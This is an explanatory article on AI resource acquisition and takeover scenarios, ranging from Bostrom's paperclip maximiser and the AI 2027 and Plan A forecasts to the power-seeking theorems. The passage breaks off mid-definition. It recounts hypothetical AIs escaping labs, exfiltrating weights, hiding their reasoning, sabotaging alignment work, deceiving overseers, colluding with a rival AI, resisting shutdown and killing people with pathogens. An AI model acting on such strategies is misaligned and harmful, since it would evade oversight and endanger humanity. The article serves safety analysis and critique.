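# Runaway resource acquisition by AI: from a local task to control of the economy and the planet

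## What is a runaway resource-acquisition scenario?

A runaway resource-acquisition scenario is a possible future in which an AI system starts with a limited task, gathers more and more of whatever helps with that task, and eventually controls the economy and then the planet's energy and matter. The system is an agent, which means it takes many actions in pursuit of a task, using tools such as code, web browsers or payment accounts. Resources here are anything that increases what an agent can do, including computing power, money, passwords, information, electricity, steel and people's cooperation.

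Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, use these scenarios to ask whether an ordinary task could lead to a catastrophe nobody wanted. Two short thought experiments from the 2000s, one about paperclips and one about chess, set the pattern for later ones.

### Paperclips and chess

The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly described a paperclip-making machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal might be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. In his scenario, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big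 mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom offered this as an illustration of how much depends on the goal the machine starts with, not as a forecast. He called the whole paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and he described what a design mistake could lead to without putting a probability on it. He still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because he thought it could help against other dangers, including weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

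Paperclips suit that purpose because nobody associates them with malice. The journalist Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom meant the example to correct an assumption picked up from science fiction, that the danger must come from a hostile organisation programming software to conquer the world. In a 2014 interview on the podcast EconTalk, part of which the blog Afflictor reprinted as *It's Just That It Would Have Some Goal That Is Indifferent To Humans*, he explained why the machine would have a reason to get rid of people even if it didn't hate them. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies are made of atoms that could go into paperclips.

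The AI researcher Steve Omohundro said at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008 that even a chess-playing robot could do harm (the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). Unless its designers are very careful, he argued, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

A later post by Omohundro, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), goes through the steps for a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would help it buy chess books and pay tutors. So it acquires the subgoals of getting more computing power and more money, though no programmer wrote them down. Its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it could consider both as ways to get better at chess.

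Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals need not be harmless themselves. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, defines the "drives" he identified as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is a bolder claim than Bostrom's because it predicts how sufficiently advanced systems of any design will behave unless their designers counteract these drives.

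Omohundro thought designers could do something, but not by adding prohibitions one at a time. In an article on the site of his company, Self-Aware Systems, the chess robot discovers that it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. Its designers give it a revulsion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from ten feet away. When they teach it that taking things by force is wrong, it hires someone else to do it. Omohundro proposed building in concern for other people from the beginning and starting with deliberately limited systems, such as ones that place a low value on any resources outside a fixed initial pool.

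Omohundro's robot has a model of the wider world, can act in that world, and judges every possible action by its effect on chess. The thought experiment applies to a real system only so far as the system shares those features. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, took the argument to be about AIs of the kind that already existed. But a standard chess engine only chooses among legal moves on a board. It has no representation of money or of its own power cable, so it cannot plan around either.

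### Goals, maximisers and misalignment

Both examples depend on the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes it as the agent's reason for being. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. The robot's final goal is to win at chess, and getting money is an instrumental goal. If money stopped helping it win, the robot would have no reason to pursue it.

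An AI needs no urge or appetite to do any of this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug like the ones people feel. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people file one because not filing leads to trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who regard advanced AI as an extreme danger, make a similar point on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, they write that a chess AI can crush a human opponent without feeling competitive.

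Filing taxes is also a small case of what Bostrom named instrumental convergence. His thesis is that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. *Basic AI drives*, on the LessWrong Wiki, gives Yudkowsky's example of resource acquisition. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy beings will need matter and energy, and so will someone who wants to fill it with paperclips. How far the thesis holds is disputed, and Bostrom himself described situations in which acquiring more resources would not be worthwhile. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the early arguments "intuitively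 compelling" but primarily philosophical, and set out to put them into mathematics.

The paperclip machine is also a maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score on its objective. Yudkowsky builds the example in *Paperclip maximizer* around this behaviour. Of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the agent prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. An action's expected score is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its score. Suppose the score is the number of paperclips. Plan A yields a million for certain. Plan B, which involves seizing a steelworks, has a 1 percent chance of yielding a billion and otherwise yields nothing. Plan B's expected score is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or 10 million, which is ten times plan A's, so the maximiser chooses plan B.

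A different scoring rule reverses the agent's choice. Suppose the agent earns one point if it makes at least a million paperclips and no points otherwise. This is a bounded objective, meaning that its score has a ceiling, so beyond some point more resources add little or nothing. Plan A now has an expected score of 1 and plan B has 0.01, so the agent leaves the steelworks alone, though it is still a maximiser and just as clever. Much of the argument over these scenarios is about which kind of objective real systems have, and whether a ceiling protects as well as it appears to in this simple case.

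A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. The paperclip example has been used to illustrate two ways this can happen. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky was the first to use the example, on a mailing list, and he has since said that he meant a different failure, in which the developers try to give the system one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to any human. Better instructions would help with the first failure but not the second, because the system would pursue something else even if its instructions were perfect.

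Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses it to answer a common objection to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that paperclips are not worth it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing disease. He argues that even a believer in objective moral truths can accept the thesis, since a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty people need to grasp those truths fully. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in theory and as physically possible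 machines. Bostrom notes that these claims about possibility do not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. They also leave open which goals real training methods tend to produce, so other evidence is needed to show that anything like the paperclip story is likely.

### Six claims

Bostrom's example goes from a mistaken goal to a transformed planet in one sentence, and other parts of his 2003 paper fill in the steps between. He thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, and that a superintelligence would quickly develop advanced weapons and molecular manufacturing, which is building objects by controlling individual molecules. Omohundro describes in far more detail how his robot acquires its subgoals, but says very little about how a thieving robot would prevail against banks, police forces and other machines.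 Later writers have described these middle steps at greater length. The full chain consists of six claims, any of which could be false.

1. The objective rewards having more. Whatever the agent is really pursuing, extra resources keep raising its expected score long after it has done the task as people understood it. This is true of a machine that maximises paperclips. It is false of an agent whose score reaches its ceiling cheaply, or whose objective subtracts enough for the resources it uses up.

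2. The system takes more than its operators granted it. An incentive is not yet an act. For this claim to hold, the agent has to obtain computing power, money or access without permission, when it could have asked for more, made do with what it had, or stopped. If Omohundro's fixed pool worked as he hoped, the claim would be false for the systems that had one.

3. It outgrows those who could stop it. People, companies, governments and other AI systems together lose the ability to halt the agent, and they lose it before they react. Bostrom's paper relies on a very fast rise in intelligence for this. The Alignment Forum's entry allows for a slower world as well, in which society has already automated so much that an AI of barely human level could take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick. The claim fails if operators notice the theft while shutting the system down still works, or if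 defenders improve as quickly as the agent does.

4. It gains control of markets and infrastructure. Here money, access and skill have to turn into the power to decide what banks, electricity grids, data centres and supply chains do, and the owners and the courts have to be unable to take that power back. Wealth alone would not be enough, since a bank can freeze a rich agent's account. People might also hand over this kind of control willingly, in which case the fourth claim could come true although the second was false.

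5. It directs physical production. Machines under the agent's direction mine, smelt, build and repair, and they build further machines, on a scale that does not depend on the consent of human workers. So long as the agent needs people to maintain its power plants or make its chips, those people can refuse, and the claim is false.

6. It uses the planet's energy and matter for its goal. The agent spends what it controls on paperclips, or chess, or whatever it is pursuing, until too little land, water and energy remains for people to live on. This could be false even if the other five were true. The agent's goal might include some concern for human beings, or it might get what it needs more cheaply somewhere other than the surface of the earth.

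## How do the best-known scenarios get from a task to the planet?

Five longer stories describe the steps that the paperclip and chess examples leave out. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four phases. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, contains a story about an AI called Sable. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (early 2025) is a short story by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, goes month by month through 2027, continues into the 2030s, and has two alternative endings. *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known by its subtitle, Plan A, is a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

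Four of the five stories contain a takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control of human affairs against people's will, in a way people cannot reverse. The main story of Plan A does not, although its AIs end up in charge of the nuclear weapons.

### Escape and secrecy

Bostrom's AI is a "seed AI", which its programmers built to improve its own intelligence. It has no particular job in the outside world, and Bostrom leaves its final goal open. In the first phase, the programmers do most of the work of improving it. The second phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than they are. Each improvement then makes it better at finding the next one, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought this could take anything from minutes to years, and he considered decades less likely. By the end, the system far surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking,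 technological research and making money, as well as at AI design.

In the third phase, the AI pretends to be docile and conceals how capable it has become, so nobody notices what it is doing or resists. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It then spreads to other machines and pays for more computing power with income from legal or illegal business. For physical work, it can hijack robots and automated laboratories, or hire or persuade people.

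The fourth phase starts once the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. It might first kill everyone with a weapon it has already spread around the world, such as self-replicating devices too thinly scattered to detect. If it is sure people can't interfere, it might simply start building, which would destroy their habitat. Bostrom pictured solar panels, reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers covering the earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks.

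He argues at length elsewhere in the book that software could improve very fast, but he says much less about how a design becomes a working machine. In the four phases, an AI that is good enough at research gets self-replicating factories more or less automatically. Without them it would need ordinary mines and factories, and the last phase would take far longer than weeks.

Sable's task is to attack famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Its developer, a fictional company called Galvanic, leaves it running for sixteen hours on 200,000 specialised chips. More knowledge and computing power would help Sable solve the problems and get other things it came to want during training. Over the night it works out that Galvanic's control stands in its way. Most of its reasoning isn't in English, so the staff can't read its plan.

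Sable first smuggles out a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs it on machines that Galvanic does not control. It gets money online, rents more chips and recruits people, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI. Later it arranges the release of an engineered virus that spreads as a mild illness and then gives its victims cancer. People need treatments and are short of workers, so they give AI more computing power and build robots to do the missing work, which provides Sable with factories. Once it can make far more advanced machinery of its own, it no longer needs people and uses up the planet.

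Much of this depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that Sable becomes much more capable when more chips work on a problem in parallel, which is why one night on a very large cluster changes so much. They do not show that such an advance is coming. A defender could answer that AI has had sudden advances before and that the plot requires only one more, but the story still depends on an unusually large jump in ability at the start.

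Clymer's AI, U3, is the successor to a commercial agent that operates a computer for its users. Its developer, OpenEye, puts it to work on AI research, and U3 also stops thinking in text that people can read. It first gains hidden control of the servers it runs on, which gives it OpenEye's computing power without buying its own, and copies later run outside the company. Officials in Washington are worried but act far too slowly. U3 uses false information to start a war between the United States and China, then releases engineered pathogens. It has prepared an industrial base, at first with human labour, so that it can survive the economy's collapse. A small number of people survive in enclosures that U3 maintains. The story takes about two years.

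The war is the least supported step. It has to be bad enough to keep both governments from noticing what U3 is doing, but it must spare the chips and power stations that U3 depends on. Clymer acknowledges the general difficulty, and interrupts the story to complain about having to write a character more intelligent than its author.

### Power that people hand over

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AIs gain resources through the growth of the company that builds them, and none escapes. The company is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because a company that automates its research can pull away from the others. Investors and customers provide the money. By August 2027, OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, without its AIs having had to steal any of it.

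Each model speeds up work on the next. In early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, the discovery of better training methods, by 50 percent. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because extra programmers bring diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks. By September the copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

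Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, discusses the main objection. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow the improvement of AI, and construction times and regulations to slow its effect on the economy. If they are right about both, the process takes decades. The scenario rejects the limit on AI improvement, on the grounds that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. According to the article, about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms.

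In "AI 2027", Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. The training also rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow area it rewarded answers that only looked honest as well. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it has almost no concern for what people want. Escaping would gain it very little, since OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility and is about to let it design its own successor.

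People do get a warning. Agent-3, assigned to test its successor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover that its work gives no reason for. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project. But because the evidence is circumstantial and China is two months behind, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

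Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. To do this, it must solve the problem that defeated its developers, which is how to give a more capable system a chosen goal. If it failed, it would have built itself a rival. *AI 2027* says Agent-4 is "up to the challenge", citing Agent-4's 300,000 fast copies. In the proposed route, Agent-4 learns to understand tiny neural networks, finds out which of its methods work on larger ones, and continues until it has methods that work at full size. *AI 2027* gives no argument that this last step would succeed, though the route depends on it.

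From November 2027, Agent-5 wins over the committee by ordinary office politics. It shows the members reassuring evidence and offers them ways to beat China, while the older AIs that are supposed to monitor it are now obsolete or complicit. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult it directly. AI 2027 deliberately doesn't give Agent-5 the ability to talk anyone into anything. It argues that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many important people already want to believe that it is safe. At this point people could still probably unplug Agent-5, so it doesn't attempt a coup. By mid-2028 it has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

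Agent-5 gets factories through an arms race. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations do not apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high wages and build what Agent-5 tells them to through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. At the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

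In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants everybody to flourish. In fact the two AIs have struck a bargain that leaves people out. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into places where people live. It builds around the people there for about three months, then decides that they are in the way. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. AI 2027 does not explain how such a weapon would work. By 2035 trillions of tons of planetary material are orbiting the sun, and the earth is covered with data centres and laboratories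 that are still doing research.

### A deal instead of a race

*AI 2027* showed what its authors feared but didn't set out what they wanted governments to do. Plan A does, and the AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government will do what the authors recommend. It makes no such assumption about China, which the authors tried to have behave as they think it really would, including by cheating.

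Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario in which the United States and China, frightened by the speed of AI progress in the late 2020s, agree to regulate it together. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise in step. In the mid-2030s development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

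These AIs are meant to work out how to align later ones and to solve most of humanity's other problems along the way. Companies and governments give them computing power, and they have little chance to take more. The data centres have such slow outside connections that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. The two governments also prepare for a breakdown of their agreement. According to the scenario text quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side can advance on the other's chips, and the owner will destroy them first.

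Here too, factories spread in special economic zones, but this time all parties monitor the zones and limit robot production. The economy grows by double-digit and sometimes triple-digit percentages each year. A "citizen's dividend" pays everyone $25,000 in 2033 and, adjusted for falling prices, $1.6 million in 2035.

Around 2040, once people are very sure that AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and the power to stop coups, while human leaders still run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, and the resulting superintelligences help human governments plan the settlement of space. The handover could be as permanent as a takeover, because a president would find it hard to remove an AI that controls the missiles. It differs from a takeover in that people choose it and the AIs are in fact aligned with their interests.

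The authors also wrote short alternatives to the main story. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists them as sabotaging China's projects, spending America's lead on safety, racing ahead, and shutting AI development down. None adds another fully worked-out takeover, and their author explained in a discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement that they stop before reaching a definite outcome. According to hardlyworking1, the authors worry most about a harmful AI design getting past every safeguard.

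That worry concerns solving the alignment problem, on which the whole plan depends. Nate Soares, whom thezvi quotes, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen but doubted that it would work as written. He expects people who work on alignment with AI help to settle on wrong answers. To guard against this, Plan A keeps the AIs locked up until the answers have been checked extensively, and Astral Codex Ten would let the pause run to 2100 if necessary. More time would allow more checking, but it cannot guarantee that a solution exists. Both Plan A and *AI 2027* assume that enough AI labour will solve the problem. Plan A's researchers align a successor with humanity, while Agent-4's researchers in *AI 2027* align one with Agent-4.

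### One AI or several, theft or permission

The stories differ mostly in how much people cooperate with the AI. Bostrom's AI, Sable and U3 all get important resources without their developers' knowledge, so better security could stop them early. It would do much less against Agent-4 and Agent-5, which lie constantly but get their chips, factories and political influence from people with the authority to grant them. The second of the six claims, that the system takes more than its operators granted it, hardly matters in that story compared with the committee's vote.

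The AIs also hide different things. Bostrom's AI hides its abilities, while Agent-5 shows its abilities openly and hides only its goals. The public can use Agent-5 from 2028. Sable operates partly in the open and partly in secret, because Galvanic sells Sable's services while escaped copies work undetected.

An AI needs less human help if it can build its own industry quickly. If Bostrom's self-replicating factories are possible, his AI can ignore people almost as soon as it has those factories. Agent-5 begins with human builders and existing factories, so it needs more political skill, because it has to stay on good terms with people for years.

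The number of AIs also matters. Bostrom, Clymer, and Yudkowsky and Soares each follow one system and its copies. *AI 2027* has two powerful rivals, and the Chinese one is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing. It could warn people, but it is misaligned too and makes a deal with Agent-5 instead. The AI Futures Project later wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. The group thought this was closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026. With more competitors, people have more chances to find an AI that will expose the others, but the AIs also have more possible partners.

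All five stories assume that a sufficiently intelligent system can do an enormous amount. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, responding to Plan A, described a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like himself who don't. Mowshowitz is on the other side, and admits in the thezvi post that he has not found an argument that persuades the doubters. The stories can't settle the disagreement either, because their writers decide which of the AI's actions succeed.

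### How seriously the authors mean it

None of these writers expects events to unfold exactly as described. Bostrom warned in his preface that many points in his book were probably wrong, and he offered the four phases as one way a takeover could go. Clymer calls his story a nightmare rather than a prediction and expects AI progress to be slower and easier to control. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the details of Sable's rise to come true either, but they are confident of the ending. They argue that you can be sure a much stronger chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will make.

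*AI 2027* uses the same comparison to explain its uncertainty. From October 2027 onwards, it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario was published as a best guess in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. For 2027, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task, it says the real pace could be up to about five times slower or faster.

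They have since moved their forecasts later. In July 2025 they announced a delay of 1.5 years in their median date, the one they thought as likely to be too early as too late, for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can. In November they explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their medians had been somewhat later even at publication. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the original race ending, and in Plan A it would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away.

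Mowshowitz considers *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far, but events up to 2026 mostly test the forecasts made with the most confidence. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could capture a government or find a use for a million robots a month. Plan A needs a different test because it does not claim to be the most likely future. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks it is the best plan anyone has written up, but says in the thezvi post that it isn't likely to happen.

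| | Bostrom's phases | Sable | Clymer's U3 | *AI 2027*, race ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for | Improving itself | Work on hard problems | Computer tasks and AI research | AI research | Alignment and other research |
| Gains first | A way onto the internet | A copy outside the company | Hidden control of its servers | The job of designing its successor | Only what people allow |
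| Money and computing power | Legal and illegal business | Money from online activity, rented chips | Its developer's servers | Investors and governments | Companies, under a treaty |
| People's response | They notice nothing | They turn to AI during an epidemic | They act too slowly | They see warnings and vote to continue | They slow down and inspect |
| Route to factories | Self-replicating machines | Robots replace sick workers | An industrial base ready for the war | Arms-race economic zones | Monitored economic zones |
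| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | A few captive survivors | Extinction in mid-2030 | Willing handover around 2040 |
| Length | Minutes to years to become superintelligent, perhaps weeks to cover the earth | One night to form a plan, longer to carry it out | About two years | Under three years from Agent-4 to extinction | About a decade from deal to handover |

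## Why would an AI with a small task want more than the task needs?

Every AI in the takeover stories has a use for more chips, money or machinery than its task seems to call for. The argument for expecting this of real agents starts from a simple fact about choice. Let A be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and let V(A) be the highest expected score that any of them offers. The agent then gains a resource, and its possible plans become the set B. If B contains every plan in A, and every old plan keeps its old expected score, then

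V(B) ≥ V(A).

The best plan in A is still available in B, so the agent can do at least as well in B as in A. This holds for any final goal, so it is a good starting point for Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence.

The result is also weak, because V(B) equals V(A) whenever the new plans are no better than the old ones. For example, a steelworks is no use to an agent that only has to add two numbers. The inequality also compares an agent that has the resource with one that lacks it, and ignores what it takes to get the resource. Acquisition takes time, which rules out plans that depended on acting at once. It can also provoke owners, police and operators, which makes the remaining plans less likely to work.

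In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. He adds that a billion dollars would help him achieve his own goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal realization" is the claim that certain things would help with many different goals, and "goal pursuit" is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the takeover scenarios need a stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit", in which agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with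 many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Even the idea of realizing a goal is less clear than it looks. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability of achieving it, and under that reading we can work out what an agent with a given objective would do.

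### An order for 1,000 paperclips

Suppose an operator asks an agent to make 1,000 paperclips and supplies enough wire. Whether the agent has a reason to seek more resources depends on how its objective scores the result, and the request is consistent with several scoring rules.

The simplest rule is to count clips, and under that rule almost any gamble for more resources is worth taking. In the steelworks example, a 1 percent chance of success was enough to justify a seizure, but a far smaller chance can be enough. If the agent can make 1,000 clips for certain, and a seized factory would let it make a billion, the attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is better than one in a million, even if failure means no clips. If the factory could make a trillion clips, a chance better than one in a billion would be enough.

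Suppose the agent scores 1 if at least 1,000 good clips exist by the deadline, and 0 otherwise. It succeeds with probability 0.99 using only what the operator supplied. A second machine, which it has no permission to use, would raise that to 0.999. An attempt to take that machine fails with probability f, in which case the operator shuts the agent down and there are no clips. The expected score of the attempt is therefore (1 − f) × 0.999, which exceeds 0.99 only if f is below 1 − 0.99/0.999, or about 0.9 percent. An agent that estimates a 2 percent chance of failure will make the clips with the machine it has.

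That restraint depends on the task being easy. If the agent had only an even chance of success on its own, and the second machine still raised it to 0.999, seizing the machine would be worth trying even if the attempt failed 49 percent of the time. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a similar case, which Turner, Smith and colleagues describe in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). An agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, at that time an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. Its objective has a ceiling, since a proof is either found or not, but while the agent is far from reaching that ceiling, it has nearly as much to gain from more resources as an agent whose objective has no limit.

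For a bounded objective to restrain an agent, a failed grab must also leave the agent worse off. Suppose the operator never notices failed attempts, so the agent can go back to its own machine and still succeed with probability 0.99. If the grab fails with probability f, its expected score is (1 − f) × 0.999 + f × 0.99, which is more than 0.99 unless the grab is certain to fail.

An AI might keep acquiring resources even after it has made all the paperclips it was asked for. Bostrom pointed out that an agent told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain that it had done so. It might have miscounted, or its memories might be false, so it could always raise its expected score a little by building more equipment to check. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his chapter on how AI goals go wrong, gives the same argument for ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure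 profusion, meaning that the AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, to people's detriment.

The argument works if checking doesn't lower the agent's score. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a remaining doubt of 0.01, and that each unit of resource halves the doubt but takes 0.0001 off the score. The first unit gains 0.005 and the second 0.0025. The sixth gains about 0.00016, which is still more than the 0.0001 deduction, but the seventh would gain only about 0.00008, so the agent stops after six units.

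Whether the agent stops at a reassuringly small amount depends on the price of resources and on how quickly its doubt shrinks. If resources become a million times cheaper, the same agent still stops after only 26 units. But this assumes that every unit halves the doubt, which is optimistic. If ten times the resources only cut the doubt to a tenth, the agent would buy 10 units at the original price and 10,000 at a millionth of it, and its demand would grow without limit as the price approached zero. The price also restrains the agent only if it counts in the agent's own score, so an electricity bill that matters only to the operator won't limit how much the agent acquires.

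Another design has the agent accept any plan with an expected score of at least, say, 0.95, instead of searching for the best one. Making the clips with its own machine scores 0.99, so the agent doesn't need to take anything. But a plan that involves seizing extra resources and works 98 percent of the time scores about 0.98, so it is acceptable too. The threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer either plan, so its choice will depend on which acceptable plan it finds first. The designers could also set the threshold so high, at 0.995 for example, that using its own machine no longer qualifies and the agent can only accept a more reliable plan, which could be one that seizes resources.

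A bound on an objective is therefore little reassurance by itself. An objective that rewards every clip up to the number of atoms in the galaxy is bounded, but an agent pursuing it would behave just like the clip counter. An agent has little reason to take more when it can easily get close to the maximum reward with what it already has, and when a failed attempt to take more would put that at risk.

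### Fighting or settling

The same arithmetic applies to conflict with humanity. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered AIs that could plausibly threaten people but couldn't be confident of winning. If such an AI expects a value of C from cooperating, S from successful aggression and F from failed aggression, then aggression is the better choice only if its chance of success is greater than (C − F)/(S − F).

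Suppose people offer an AI a million units of resources to cooperate. If it fights them instead, it gets a billion units if it wins and one if it loses. An AI that values every unit equally should fight if its chance of winning is above about 0.1 percent. An AI that values each tenfold increase equally, so that one, a million and a billion units are worth 0, 6 and 9 to it, should fight only if its chance is above two in three. An AI that has no use for more than half a million units gains nothing by fighting, however good its chances, as long as it trusts the offer.

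The second AI is risk-averse about resources: it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. In a later abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that most utility functions lead to such risk aversion, apart from a narrow class of exceptions that would include the clip counter. If Shulman is right, the reasoning behind instrumental convergence also gives many AIs a reason to accept a credible offer unless they are very sure of winning. Designers could strengthen the effect by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, or that are more risk-averse than usual. People could also commit to making cooperation more attractive relative to successful aggression.

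Offering an AI a bargain protects people best when the AI is of middling strength. When it is almost certain to win, even a very cautious AI does better by fighting, unless it is satisfied with what it already has. Shulman acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI could seize what it wanted. The offer also has to be credible, and it is a separate question whether people could make a lasting bargain with a much stronger AI.

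### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Examples like these cannot show how common resource-seeking objectives are. Turner and colleagues tried to prove a result that holds for most objectives. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state has a reward, and the agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

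In their simplest example the agent stands at a junction. It can go left or right into one of two small rooms, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left room has one place where it can stay for good, and the right room has two. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

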